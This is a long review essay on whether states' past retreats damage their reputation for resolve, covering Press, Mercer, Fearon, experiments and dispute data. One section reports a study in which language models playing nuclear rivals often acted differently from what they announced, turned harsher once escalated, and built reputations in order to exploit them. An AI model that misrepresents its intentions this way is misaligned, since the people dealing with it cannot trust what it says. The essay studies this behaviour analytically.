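Kennedy's reasoning is a bigger problem for Press's argument. Kennedy said that the Soviets could not stay passive "after all their statements". He assumed that Khrushchev had a reputation to protect and would run risks to protect it, so he was including R in his estimate of the Soviet calculation. An observer who reasons this way will find a threat more credible because the adversary made it publicly, even if the observer ignores whether the adversary carried out its earlier threats. Press notes a related asymmetry in a passage of his book quoted in The American Conservative's *The Politics of “Credibility”*. He says that leaders who ignore an enemy's record still assume the enemy is watching theirs.

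### How much the Soviet result proves

The growth in Soviet credibility is strong evidence against the strong version of past actions theory, in which the record outweighs everything else, but weaker evidence against the view that the record has some effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the growth of Soviet forces alone would have raised the American estimate of the chance that Khrushchev would act from 30 to 60 percent, and that the missed deadlines lowered it by 10 percentage points. Officials in 1962 would then have put the chance at 50 percent, higher than before even though the retreats had damaged Soviet credibility.

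The retreats may also have revealed very little. Khrushchev's threats risked nuclear war, and almost any government would hesitate to carry them out. Suppose a resolute Soviet leader would carry out such a threat 15 percent of the time and an irresolute one 5 percent, and Washington initially thinks the two equally likely. When the deadline passes without action, the chance that he is resolute falls from 50 percent to 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.95), or about 47 percent. An observer who cared about the record and reasoned well would hardly have changed their mind. But this defence also weakens the reputation theorists' case, because if retreats from the most dangerous threats reveal so little, leaders have less reason to fear that such a retreat would damage their own reputation.

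Press's documents also cover only one side of these crises. Slantchev (2019) writes that Khrushchev took the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed landing in Cuba in April 1961, as a sign of Kennedy's inexperience. In his account, Khrushchev moved to exploit this at Vienna and then with the Berlin Wall, and was looking for another diplomatic victory when Castro asked for help defending Cuba. Khrushchev was inferring a trait from past behaviour, although the trait was inexperience rather than a lack of resolve. If Slantchev is right, an inference from past actions helped bring about the Cuban missile crisis, in which Press finds no such inference on the American side.

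### Interests that observers infer from past behaviour

In *Revisiting Reputation*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo mainly object that Press treats interests as an alternative to reputation, although perceived interests partly depend on it. Observers use a state's past concessions to judge how much it cares about an issue, and in the formal models this is the main way past behaviour should matter. Press's theory and reputation theory therefore both predict that historians will find files full of talk about interests.

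Hitler's speech contains a small example of the route. Poland had asked Britain for a loan to rearm, and Britain had offered only credits for buying British goods. Hitler concluded that Britain did not really want to support Poland, since it would not risk eight million pounds there after putting five hundred million into China. The example shows how easily a tally of arguments can count an inference from conduct as a point about interests. It doesn't show whether lessons carry over from earlier crises, because the British behaviour belonged to the same dispute.

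Press accepts that if leaders used an adversary's record to judge its interests, that would count as evidence that reputations matter. But he mainly searches for leaders who explicitly cite past crises, so he would miss many such cases, which count against his argument.

Historians would need records showing where an estimate of interests came from to tell the two theories apart. For example, a rival might give up a border town in March, and in June a minister might say that it has only a 20 percent chance of fighting for a similar town nearby because the town means little to it. The June document fits either theory. An estimate from February would be more useful. If the minister already put the chance at 20 percent, the retreat did not change his estimate. If he put it at 60 percent, and neither side's forces nor the town's trade had changed since, the retreat probably explains the drop.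 A staff paper listing the evidence for its estimate would be better still, as would estimates from two officials who had the same military figures, only one of whom knew about the retreat.

Silence about an adversary's past is harder to interpret. Suppose that officials who relied on the adversary's record mentioned it in one document out of five. The chance that they would leave it out of twenty documents in a row is 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1 percent, so a long silence would be strong evidence for Press's view. But this calculation assumes that each document is an independent chance to mention the record. If officials discussed it once, settled on a view of the adversary's interests and moved on, they could easily leave it out of the next twenty documents.

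Reviews of Trager's book raise two further problems with inferring beliefs from diplomatic papers. Hall points out that recorded reasons leave out whatever the writers overlooked or took for granted, and Anne Sartori notes that diplomats may write to impress their superiors or to promote the policy they prefer. Hall reports Trager's partial answer, which is that officials have to win arguments with their colleagues, so the reasons they give matter even if they have others. This also helps Press, because if an adversary's past retreats were persuasive in the Cabinet Room, an official who wanted to call Khrushchev's bluff had a strong incentive to mention them.

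Much of the later scholarship no longer treats the two theories as mutually exclusive. Frank Harvey and John Mitton argue that states look at an adversary's past actions as well as its current capabilities and interests. A sympathetic reviewer for Air University Press complains that they explain little about when past actions outweigh capabilities and interests. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* describes the books it reviews as an important step towards consensus that reputation matters, at least under certain conditions.

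The Berlin crises would be a good place to apply the before-and-after test, because the first deadline passed on a known date. The test would compare how much American and British officials thought Berlin was worth to Khrushchev, and how much they thought he feared war, in the months before and after May 1959. If those estimates held steady while officials grew more worried about Soviet missiles, Press is right about the period. If officials came to think that Berlin mattered less to him or that he feared war more, the retreat did hurt his credibility, and the missiles hid the loss by raising Soviet credibility by a larger amount.

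## How observers explain a state that backs down

Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) draws on social psychology to argue that how leaders explain another state's behaviour depends on whether they liked what it did. The explanation affects what they expect in the next crisis. In 1961, an American official might have remembered that Khrushchev had let his first Berlin deadline pass. If Khrushchev had backed down because he was timid, he would probably give way again, but if the moment had merely been unfavourable, his retreat was a poor guide to what he would do next. Press, by contrast, asks whether leaders consult an adversary's record at all.

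### Unwelcome acts and welcome ones

According to Mercer, a state gains a reputation only if observers explain its behaviour by its character (a dispositional explanation) rather than its circumstances (a situational one), and then use that explanation to predict what it will do next. Suppose a country hands over a disputed island. It gains a reputation for timidity if a neighbour decides that it is timid and expects it to yield again, but not if the neighbour thinks it yielded because its fleet was in dock, since the fleet will be back at sea next year.

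He then claims that people tend to blame an act they dislike on the character of whoever did it, and to attribute an act they welcome to circumstances. Maeda's *Reputation as a Means of Deterrence and Compellence* illustrates this with a state that relies on a stronger partner for protection. If the partner defends it, the state thinks its own economic value left the partner little choice, but if the partner stays out, the state thinks the partner is weak.

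Adversaries want a state to back down and allies usually want it to stand firm, so the same act leads them to different conclusions:

| Observer | The state stands firm | The state backs down |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Unwelcome, so explained by character: the state can gain a reputation for resolve | Welcome, so explained by circumstances: no reputation for irresolution |
| Ally | Welcome, so explained by circumstances: no reputation for resolve | Unwelcome, so explained by character: the state can gain a reputation for irresolution |

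If this is right, a government cannot reassure its allies by fighting, and it has no reason to fear that a retreat will embolden its enemies.

But the table doesn't establish the book's conclusion that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. In the carry-over example, an observer who learned from both firmness and retreats began with a 60 percent estimate that the invented defender would stand firm. With full carry-over, that estimate rose to 75 percent after firmness or fell to 37.5 percent after a retreat. Mercer's adversary learns only from firmness, so its estimates are 75 and 60 percent. His ally learns only from retreats, so its estimates are 60 and 37.5 percent. Standing firm rather than retreating still gains the defender 15 points with the adversary and 22.5 with the ally, compared with 37.5 in the original example, so R is smaller than Schelling's view implies but greater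 than zero.

The difference also affects who attacks. A challenger that attacks when it puts the chance of resistance below 50 percent now leaves the defender alone after a retreat, because its estimate stays at 60 percent. Firmness still deters the more eager challenger from that example. To get from the table to his conclusion, Mercer needs a further assumption, such as that adversaries expect a state to be resolute from the start and so learn nothing when it stands firm.

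### Three crises before the First World War

Mercer tested his theory against deterrence theory, which predicts that observers learn from both firmness and retreat. He devotes a chapter each to the Moroccan crisis of 1905–06, the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09 and the Agadir crisis of 1911. These are good cases because much the same great powers confronted one another three times in six years, twice over Morocco, so lessons from one crisis should have carried over to the next if they ever do. *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line* (Appel 2013) excerpts a 2013 article in which Mercer says that leaders in the pre-war crises did worry about their reputations, but that their worries were often mistaken. One document from each crisis illustrates the kind of inference in dispute.

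In 1905 Germany challenged French plans to control Morocco. Britain had become France's partner the year before, and according to Small Wars Journal, one German option was to raise the threat of war to deter Britain from helping France. In June the French foreign minister, Théophile Delcassé, resigned under German pressure. Arthur Balfour, the British prime minister, wrote to Edward VII that this showed French weakness, and that Britain could not at present count on France as an effective force. As Mercer would predict, Balfour took a partner's unwelcome retreat as a sign that it was weak. But the words "at present" suggest that he was not describing a fixed trait, and Britain, under a new government, backed France at the 1906 conference that settled the crisis.

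In October 1908 Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia-Herzegovina, over protests from Serbia and its patron, Russia. In March 1909 Germany demanded that Russia accept the annexation, and Russia, still recovering from its defeat by Japan, gave way. That September Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, wrote to his Austrian counterpart that he regretted they had missed a chance to deal with Serbia that was unlikely to return under such favourable conditions. If he had thought the Russians irresolute by nature, he could have expected another chance soon. He seems to have explained Russia's retreat by its circumstances, as Mercer expects an adversary to do. Press expects the same, since Moltke's "conditions" were largely a matter of military power.

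France and Germany then tried to settle their quarrel over Morocco with an economic agreement in February 1909, but 1914-1918-online's *Moroccan Crises 1905-1911* says it had almost no real consequences. In July 1911, after French troops had marched on Fez, Germany sent a gunboat to the port of Agadir. David Lloyd George, a British minister, warned publicly that Britain would not let others treat it as if it did not matter, and Germany settled for a piece of the French Congo. In November, the German Conservative leader Ernst von Heydebrand told the Reichstag that these events had shown Germans where their enemy stood. He explained Britain's unwelcome firmness by its character, but the trait he saw was hostility. A reputation for resolve is a belief that a state will risk war, which observers need not hold to consider that state an enemy.

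Three documents are not enough to test the theory, and Miller's *Shadow of the Past* draws a different lesson from the same crises. It finds that states with a reputation as reliable allies found other reliable allies more easily. A state proves its reliability partly by standing firm when a partner needs help. Mercer's theory implies that the partner will attribute this firmness to circumstances. If Miller is right, partners gave the state at least some credit for it.

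Mercer later extended his argument to Korea, which had been Schelling's main example. When North Korea attacked in 1950, Acheson, by then secretary of state, was certain that American credibility was at stake. The American Conservative's *The Cult of "Credibility"* quotes Mercer as saying that the French feared American resolve would start a major war over a place of little strategic value. So an ally thought the United States was resolute, which the table seems to rule out. Mercer's theory can explain this because it depends on whether the observer wants the act. Allies don't always want firmness, and the French did not welcome what they expected the Americans to do.

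### Tang's argument from anarchy

Shiping Tang (2005) goes further than Mercer and argues that reputations for resolve cannot form at all. His reason is anarchy, meaning that no authority above states can enforce their promises. His reasoning may be that a government that wrongly assumes an enemy is timid or an ally is loyal may lose a war, and nobody will rescue it. It therefore plans for a resolute enemy and an undependable ally, whatever either has done before. Tang calls politicians' concern with their reputation for resolve a "cult", which in Maeda's summary means that it is irrational.

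On this reasoning, observers would hold much the same pessimistic beliefs as in Mercer's theory, but they would hold them regardless of what happened. In Mercer's theory, an adversary raises its estimate of a state's resolve after the state stands firm, while in Tang's it would have assumed the state was resolute anyway. Comparing observers' estimates from before and after a crisis could distinguish the two theories.

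A government can plan for the worst without believing it will happen. A homeowner who insures against fire doesn't expect the house to burn down, but still knows that wooden houses burn more often than brick ones. Similarly, a government with limited forces must judge which neighbour is more likely to fight in order to decide which frontier to leave thinly guarded. Some governments don't plan for the worst at all, as when the Argentine junta bet in 1982 that Britain would not fight for the Falklands.

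### Objections to Mercer's theory

During the 2013 debate in Washington over whether to bomb Syria, opponents of a strike could cite an "emerging consensus" among scholars. According to *Fighting for Credibility* (Harvey and Mitton, 2016), this consensus rested mainly on historical case studies by Mercer, Press and Ted Hopf. Mercer's studies had already met serious objections by then.

Shannon and Dennis (2007), in *Militant Islam and the Futile Fight for Reputation*, examined how militant Islamists saw American and Soviet interventions in the Muslim world from the 1980s onwards. They argue that the militants took withdrawals they welcomed as evidence of irresolution, and that their biases kept them from crediting an enemy with resolve when it stood firm. Both claims contradict Mercer's theory, which predicts that these adversaries would explain a withdrawal by circumstances and firmness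 by character.

In a 1998 interview with the American network ABC, Osama bin Laden cited the U.S. withdrawals from Beirut and Somalia as proof that American soldiers were weak and would run. He was also trying to recruit followers, so he had reason to say this even if he didn't believe it. But if his followers believed him, the claim had the same effect on them whether or not he was sincere.

Shannon and Dennis agree with Mercer that fighting for reputation is futile, because it would not impress the militants. Yet their findings give a government some reason to stay in a war it has already entered, since leaving would confirm what the militants say about the government. Their evidence therefore weakens Mercer's theory more than his advice, though the advice is safer for a state that has not yet sent troops.

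Another difficulty is deciding who counts as an outsider. Maeda reports Dale Copeland's objection that Mercer assumes allies see each other as "the other". People usually attribute their own side's good conduct to its good character, so if members of a long-standing alliance regard one another as one team, they may attribute a partner's firmness to its resolve. Unless we can say beforehand which allies see themselves as one team, Mercer's theory can fit either result.

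Paul Huth welcomed Mercer's book as the first clear statement of "a non-rational, choice-based theory of reputations". He and Copeland published long responses in the journal Security Studies in 1997, and Maeda credits Huth with clarifying the concepts. One conceptual problem is that Mercer's definition leaves out much of what a government has reason to fear. Observers who explain a state's retreat by its situation should still expect it to retreat again unless that situation changes. Suppose Moltke attributed Russia's retreat in 1909 entirely to the state of its army. On Mercer's definition, Russia then had no reputation with him for irresolution. But if the army was no better two years later, Moltke should have expected Russia to give way again, and Russia would have suffered for it just as if he had thought it timid.

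### What experiments can measure

Archives rarely record why an official thought an adversary had backed down, so some researchers ask people directly. In an early experiment that Maeda describes, Dustin Tingley and Barbara Walter had pairs of people repeatedly play a deterrence game, and the players gradually built reputations for resolve.

Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents compare states whose attributes vary randomly and independently, to estimate how much each attribute shifts judgments of resolve. They found that ordinary citizens are "intuitive deterrence theorists" who rely heavily on capabilities, stakes, signals and past actions. Past actions mattered even to respondents who had information about power and interests, which is evidence against the strict form of current calculus theory, at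 least as an account of how ordinary people think. The respondents also saw democracies as less resolved than autocracies, as did a group of elite decision makers.

Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2022) ask in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* whether foreigners also learn about a leader's resolve from what the leader does at home. They begin with Ronald Reagan's firing of 11,345 striking air traffic controllers in 1981, which his national security adviser called Reagan's first foreign policy decision.

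In the model, an observer watches a leader stand firm or back down over a domestic matter, then decides whether to challenge the leader over a foreign one. The observer learns more when the two matters carry similar costs and when the leader cares more about the domestic one. If the costs are very different or the leader cares very little, the observer learns nothing. A leader who has protesters shot shows a tolerance for deaths, and war causes deaths too. A leader who is fighting to stay in power has little attention to spare for what foreign governments will conclude, so the choice is less likely to be a show put on for them.

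They tested this in June 2021 on 1,878 people recruited through an online survey platform. Respondents read about Arcadia, a fictional non-democracy and regional power that might send its navy to occupy a disputed sea if the United States imposed a blockade there. Each respondent then saw five profiles of Arcadia's leader, one at a time. Every profile listed four domestic choices and the leader's conduct in an earlier crisis, and in each case the leader was randomly described as having stood firm or backed down. Respondents rated how likely the leader was to send the navy. The table shows how much each act, compared with the milder alternative, changed the chance that respondents judged the leader likely to send it.

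| What the leader had done | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Fought in an earlier international crisis | 26 |
| Ordered police to repress protests by force | 24 |
| Taken power in a violent coup | 11 |
| Refused to compromise over a major domestic policy | 7 |
| Gone ahead with a controversial speech | about 2 |

The effects of repression and of the earlier crisis were too close to tell apart statistically. In a smaller experiment that Goldfien and colleagues ran in January 2022, 486 people judged a future Chinese leader in a dispute over the South China Sea. Domestic choices mattered again, but this time no single one was as informative as the leader's conduct in an international crisis.

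The 26-point effect is large, but it doesn't refute Mercer, because it measures the gap between a leader who fought and one who backed down. Mercer also predicts this gap for adversaries, who he argues learn from firmness but not from retreat. Testing whether a retreat lowers a leader's standing would require another group of respondents who knew nothing about the leader's past conduct. Mercer would be right about adversaries if ratings after a retreat matched that group's, and wrong if they were lower. The American respondents judged only an adversary, so the results don't test his claims about allies.

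The study gives some support to the idea that people draw conclusions about character. In follow-up questions, about three quarters of those asked agreed that a coup or violent repression reveals something about the leader's disposition. But the researchers suggested this explanation, and some who agreed may not have thought of it on their own.

Earlier research suggests that leaders judge much as survey respondents do. Goldfien and colleagues cite Kertzer's comparison of 48 experiments run on both elites and the public, which found no statistically detectable difference in 88 percent of 162 effects. The bigger problem is that the researchers showed respondents the leader's record. In a real crisis, officials would have to recall that record unprompted while reading hundreds of cables about troop movements, and Press claims that they don't think of it.

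### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, replaced the human respondents with three language models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

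The actions of Claude and GPT-5.2 matched their announcements 72 to 75 percent of the time, and Gemini's did only half the time. Opponents rated the recent signals of Claude and GPT-5.2 as highly credible in about half of their assessments, compared with 21 percent for Gemini's. Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time when little was at stake, but once a game had escalated to the nuclear level, most of its actions were harsher than announced. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne 2026), a shorter account for a general audience, says the models cultivated reputations and then exploited them.

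Some of the written assessments go against Mercer's prediction about adversaries. In one game against Claude, GPT-5.2 repeatedly did less than it had threatened. Mercer's theory predicts that an adversary will attribute such welcome restraint to circumstances rather than character, but Claude's assessment called its opponents "systematic bluffers".

This kind of explanation could have serious consequences, because GPT-5.2's restraint depended on the situation. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. Before the last turn of one deadline game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of not following through and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign, which the simulation's random accident rule turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini's record of its opponent's behaviour was fairly accurate, but it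 came from turns when the deadline was still some way off.

Credibility did not prevent conflict either, and Payne found that conflict sped up when both sides were highly credible. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, so opponents could observe restraint but never an open concession. The games therefore contain no example of the retreats that Schelling and Mercer argue about.

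The study's design prompted much of the strategic assessment that Payne describes as unprompted. Each model was given a memory of its opponent's behaviour that gave most weight to recent turns but kept major betrayals prominent however old they were. Each model also had to judge its opponent's credibility every turn. The results show that these models can use an opponent's record when they have it and must assess it, but not that they would look for it unasked or that human leaders reason the same way.

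## Whether states that back down are challenged more often

Press looked for references to an adversary's record in papers that officials wrote during crises. But a state's reputation may have most of its effect earlier, when other governments decide whether to start a crisis. Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, explains why this makes evidence from within crises hard to interpret.

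### Who gets into a crisis

Fearon models a crisis as four decisions. A challenger either threatens or leaves things as they are. If it threatens, the defender either makes a counter-threat, for instance by mobilising troops, or gives in. The challenger then acts or drops its demand, and if it acts, the defender fights or gives in. Leaders who make a public threat and then back down face *audience costs*, which are punishments from people at home. A state that would not fight over the issue therefore has a reason not to threaten.

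When a challenger makes the first of these decisions, it can rely only on what it already knows about the defender, such as its alliances, forces and record. If it expects the defender to fight, it will threaten only if it wants the prize enough to risk a war. If it expects the defender to give way, it may threaten just to see what it can get. A defender that others expect to fight should therefore face few challenges, and most of those should come from governments that are very hard to dissuade.

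Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 governments have a quarrel with a defender. Twenty are determined and will threaten and then attack no matter what the defender does. The other 80 are opportunists, who drop their demands if the defender threatens to resist. If the defender has a record of standing firm, perhaps only five opportunists challenge it, so it faces 25 challenges and its counterthreats work in five of them, or 20 percent. If it has a record of giving way, perhaps 60 opportunists challenge it, so it faces 80 challenges and its counterthreats work in 60, or 75 percent.

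A historian who compared only the crises would conclude that giving way makes a state's threats more effective, when in fact it has more than tripled the number of challenges. (The example assumes that opportunists take a counterthreat equally seriously from either defender, which is generous to the one that usually gives way.)

Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, finds this pattern in July 1914. Austrian leaders expected Serbia to reject their ultimatum, so when Serbia mobilised they believed it would fight, and they went ahead anyway. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, seems to have thought Russia about as likely as not to fight, and Britain less likely. The Germans never fully believed British warnings, even the clearest, which reached Berlin on 29 July. But that warning led Bethmann to urge restraint on Vienna, because he had not planned on a war with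 Britain. The warning came too late, and Fearon thinks an earlier one might have worked.

The selection argument also suggests why officials in a crisis say so little about old retreats. A challenger has already considered the defender's record in deciding to threaten, but it still needs new information, such as whether the fleet has sailed. This is a good answer to Press's German case, since Germany was the challenger in 1938 and 1939, but a weaker one to his Soviet cases, where Moscow had started the crises and American officials were judging the challenger. Those officials had not chosen when to start the crises after studying Khrushchev's record, so one would expect them to bring it up if they thought it useful.

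### Argentina before the invasion

Argentina used Britain's record in this way during the Falklands crisis. Britain would not force the islanders to accept a transfer, but precedents suggested to Costa Méndez, Argentina's foreign minister, that it would bargain if Argentina pushed harder. In his view, Britain had abandoned 600,000 of its own subjects in Rhodesia. After the landing, according to *Revisiting Reputation*, Argentine representatives repeated that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight, but did not cite the precedents.

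Most scholars agree that the junta also wanted to divert attention from its troubles at home. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo accept this, but think the junta would probably not have invaded if it had judged British resolve correctly. The domestic motive helps to explain why the junta kept its troops on the islands while the task force sailed south. The selection argument alone does not explain this, because a challenger that expects no resistance should be fairly easy to dissuade. But the junta had taken the islands in public, so withdrawing would have carried heavy audience costs. A challenger that misreads the record can therefore start a war even if it learns the truth before the fighting begins.

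### What 58 crises can show

Much of the early statistical work on reputation nonetheless studied crises already under way. Huth's 1988 article *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* analysed 58 cases of *extended immediate deterrence*, in which one state threatened another, and a third, the defender, threatened to fight on the victim's behalf. Huth compiled the cases, the earliest from 1885, with Bruce Russett. The defender's threat worked in 34 of them.

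Huth's results on past behaviour were mixed. A defender's threat was more likely to fail if the defender had backed down in its last crisis with the same challenger, as the reputational view predicts, but also if it had bullied that challenger into retreating. The defender's past behaviour towards other states made no clear difference.

Fearon noticed that Huth's comparison group included pairs of states with no earlier crisis. Threats failed in only 2 of those 18 cases, but in about half of the 40 cases with an earlier crisis. (The article reports 18 failures among the 40, but the data contain 24 failures in total, which implies 22.) When he compared the kinds of past behaviour, the differences he found would arise by chance about one time in three. He inferred that an earlier clash mattered, however the states had behaved in it. In his view, each state had shown that it would run risks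 over some issue, so a challenger that came back expected resistance and was ready for it.

This leaves open whether backing down does any harm. With only forty cases, divided among retreats, bullying and stalemates, the test could easily miss a real effect. Fearon says only that he cannot use these data to reject the possibility that past behaviour makes no difference.

Fearon found some support for the selection argument in other parts of the data. A defender allied with the threatened state was slightly more likely to fight when its threat failed, but its threat was less likely to work. The same was true of defenders that were close neighbours of the threatened state, though the evidence was weaker. Trade did not fit the argument, because defenders that traded heavily with the threatened state were more likely to fight for it and their threats were, if anything, more likely to work. Fearon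 calls this result anomalous.

Power seems to affect which issues challengers choose. When a minor power challenged a state that a major power then defended, the minor power backed off in 18 of 20 cases. These governments very likely knew they were weaker before the crises began. Fearon thinks they were mostly probing, over issues on which the major power might not care enough to respond. For instance, Iraq threatened Kuwait in 1961, soon after Kuwait negotiated its independence from Britain, and retreated when Britain stepped in. So Press may be right that power matters a great deal, even though much of its effect comes before the crises he studied.

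Interests matter at that stage too. Vesna Danilovic studied deterrence among major powers from 1895 to 1985, and her article *The sources of threat credibility in extended deterrence* (2001) reports that a power's interests in the region of a dispute strongly affected both whether deterrence crises began and how they ended. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite her later book as finding that interests predict the success of extended deterrence better than reputation does.

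That ranks two influences but doesn't show that the weaker one has no effect. In *Reputation for resolve, interests, and conflict* (2012), Danilovic and Joe Clare conclude from deterrence crises in the same period that reputation matters, but that its effect is "indirect at best" and depends on a state's interests. This is hard to reconcile with the strong version of Schelling's view and fits better with the objection to Press that observers infer interests partly from past actions.

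### The 2015 study of general deterrence

*Revisiting Reputation* tests whether backing down leads to more challenges, using a list of 2,332 militarized disputes between states from 1816 to 2001, ranging from threats and border violations to wars. For each year and each ordered pair of states, the study records whether the first state started a dispute with the second. Germany challenging France in 1905 is therefore a separate case from France challenging Germany that year. The order matters because a government that has just backed down may start a dispute to repair its image. A study that ignored who started each dispute would count this one as a challenge the government faced because it had backed down.

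Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo count a state as having backed down if it yielded in a dispute without using force. They leave out states that fought and lost, because observers might admire them for fighting. Egypt, for example, lost the 1973 war with Israel but showed that it was willing to fight a stronger opponent. A retreat scores 1 in the following year, and the score then falls by 0.1 a year until it reaches zero. The ten-year limit is an assumption about how long observers remember, so the study does not show that reputations last that long. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also tried other rates of decay.

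The study controls for the following:

- the balance of capabilities between the two states, and their combined capabilities
- whether both are democracies
- whether they share a land border or lie within 150 miles of each other by sea
- whether they are allied to each other
- whether one or both are major powers
- how many disputes the potential target had been in over the previous ten years
- how the risk of a dispute changes over time

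Controlling for the number of recent disputes is especially important, because a state in many disputes has more chances both to back down and to face new challenges. Without this control, a state that had yielded the year before was more than two and a half times as likely to face a challenge as one that had not yielded in ten years. Adding the control shrinks the difference, but it remains large (see the first row of the table).

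| Comparison | Difference in the chance of a challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, compared with not yielding in ten years | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out the state it had yielded to | About 60 percent higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, compared with not doing so in ten years (new territorial challenges only) | More than 15 times as high |
| No victory by force in ten years, compared with a victory last year | 50 percent higher |

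The increase in the first row is slightly larger than the difference between a pair of full democracies and a pair that includes a full autocracy, but smaller than the effects of many of the power variables. The absolute increase may be small for any one pair. If a state had a 1 in 1,000 chance of challenging another in a given year, doubling that chance would raise it to only 2 in 1,000. But for a state with 50 such potential challengers, the yearly risk of at least one challenge would rise from about 5 percent to nearly 10 percent.

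A separate data set of international crises gave similar estimates. States with higher scores on a different measure of their record also faced more challenges. This measure subtracts a state's victories from its retreats and divides by all its disputes, with recent ones counting more. For example, a state that backed down last year, reached a stalemate three years ago and won a war five years ago gets weights of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Its score is (0.9 − 0.5) / (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5), or about 0.19, on a scale from −1 for a state that always fights and wins to 1 for one that always backs down.

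These findings count against both Press's and Mercer's theories, which imply that retreating should not invite further challenges. The result for victories does fit Mercer's theory, since he accepts that adversaries can learn from firmness.

But the victory result is less secure, because the effect is close to zero unless the study controls for the number of recent disputes. The study offers the reasonable explanation that winners of wars tend to get into many disputes, which hides the benefit of winning.

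The estimate also covers only states that fought and won, but a government deciding whether to fight does not know how the war will end. Schwartz argues that a war can leave a country weary and less willing to fight again, and that foreign governments notice. According to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *In Practice*, he thinks this is most likely when the war aims at regime change, involves few direct security interests, costs a great deal or ends in defeat. Such a war may therefore not bring the deterrent benefit that recent victors seem to gain.

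### What else a retreat may reveal

Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, a political scientist who studies threats made by the United States, objects in *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016) that the study measures how disputes ended, not what anyone believed about a state's resolve. She reads the results as showing only that states good at winning disputes are less likely to end up in new ones. She is right about the measurement, and backing down can be associated with several things besides a reputation for irresolution.

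One of these is military weakness. The study's measure of capabilities combines population, economic and military factors, so it accounts for small countries both yielding more and being easier to threaten. It would miss a temporary problem, such as a mutiny. The study would also miss the loss of an outside protector, because its alliance control covers only alliances between the potential challenger and its target.

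Low interest in the issue is harder to classify. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo treat it as part of low resolve, so if other governments learn from a retreat that a state cares little about its colonies, that is a reputational effect. But if they already knew, the state's indifference would explain both the retreat and the next challenge without any change in its reputation. The study does not control for how much a state values what a challenger wants.

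The most serious problem is lasting vulnerability, for a reason that follows from Fearon's own argument. States usually back down in response to a challenge, and challengers pick states that they expect to give way, so states that yield were probably attractive targets beforehand. Suppose that vulnerable states have an 8 percent chance of being challenged each year and secure ones have a 2 percent chance, whatever they did in the past. If 75 percent of the states that recently yielded are vulnerable, compared with 20 percent of the rest, the average risk is 6.5 percent for those that yielded and 3.2 percent for the rest. States that yielded would then be challenged about twice as often, even if no observer had drawn any conclusion from their retreat.

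Two of the paper's checks reduce this worry. The first used only potential targets that had been in at least one dispute in the previous ten years, which removes the most sheltered states. The second compared each pair of states with itself over time, which removes the influence of permanent features such as an indefensible border. The effect of yielding remained in both. Neither check accounts for temporary vulnerability, such as a civil war that makes a government yield one year and tempts a neighbour to challenge it the next.

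A concession can also make a state weaker, as when Czechoslovakia lost a line of forts under the Munich Agreement. Germany could see that Czechoslovakia was weaker without thinking its leaders timid, and an index of population and industry would barely reflect the loss of the forts.

Some of the fifteenfold increase for territory is probably due to claims that existed before the retreat. A state that has just yielded over territory already had a territorial dispute, while many states in the comparison group had none. The study controls for whether two states are neighbours, but not for whether one claims the other's land. Retreats in disputes over other matters had a far smaller effect on territorial challenges, which was not statistically significant. If retreating led others to believe that a state was generally timid, that effect should have been larger.

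The table's second row leaves out the state that received the concession, so the effect there cannot come entirely from one challenger returning for more. This is the study's best evidence for reputation, because the remaining challengers had only observed the retreat. But they could also have observed other signs of weakness, such as a civil war, and issued their challenges for that reason.

Other problems could make the study understate the harm of backing down. A concession sometimes settles a quarrel, which leaves the challenger with less to demand. This may explain an apparent conflict in the results of an earlier study by Joseph Grieco, which found that states that had not used force in past crises were more likely to face another challenge from the same opponent, but that states that had been defeated were less likely to.

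The study is strong evidence that retreats predict challenges and moderate evidence that beliefs about resolve are part of the reason. If reputation plays no part, the whole association must come from vulnerabilities that the controls miss. This is possible, but those vulnerabilities would have to change over time, be visible to states outside the original dispute, and be largely unrelated to measured military power.

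### A threat that Saddam Hussein believed

Pfundstein Chamberlain's own evidence concerns *compellent* threats, which are meant to make a target change what it is doing. In an earlier article for War on the Rocks, she reasoned that if following through builds credibility, American threats should become more effective as the United States carries out more of them. They should also work better against a target if the United States has carried one out against it before. She found that the United States followed through on every compellent threat it made in a crisis between 1945 and 2007, but that since the Cold War these threats have failed more often than they have succeeded.

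This is good evidence that a record of carrying out threats is not enough to make targets concede. It is weak evidence about what a state loses by backing down, because a country that always followed through has no retreats to compare. The selection argument also applies, since governments that feared American force may have avoided confrontations with the United States altogether, leaving the more stubborn ones to receive its threats.

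Her main example is Iraq. By her account, Saddam Hussein believed in 2003 that the United States would attack and still refused to concede, so the threat failed even though it was credible. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reply that he still relied on the American record, but to judge how many casualties the United States would tolerate rather than whether it would attack. He had seen it leave Lebanon after losing marines there, stop short of Baghdad in 1991, pull out of Somalia and avoid casualties over Kosovo, and he concluded that it would not accept the losses needed to overthrow him.

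Pfundstein Chamberlain does not deny that Saddam considered America's past conflicts. She distinguishes the willingness to start military action from the willingness to make sacrifices for it and the willingness to inflict violence on the opponent. Saddam thought the United States had plenty of the first but too little of the other two. She argues that this is a common problem for a very powerful country, because it can use limited force so easily that doing so reveals almost nothing about how much more it would endure.

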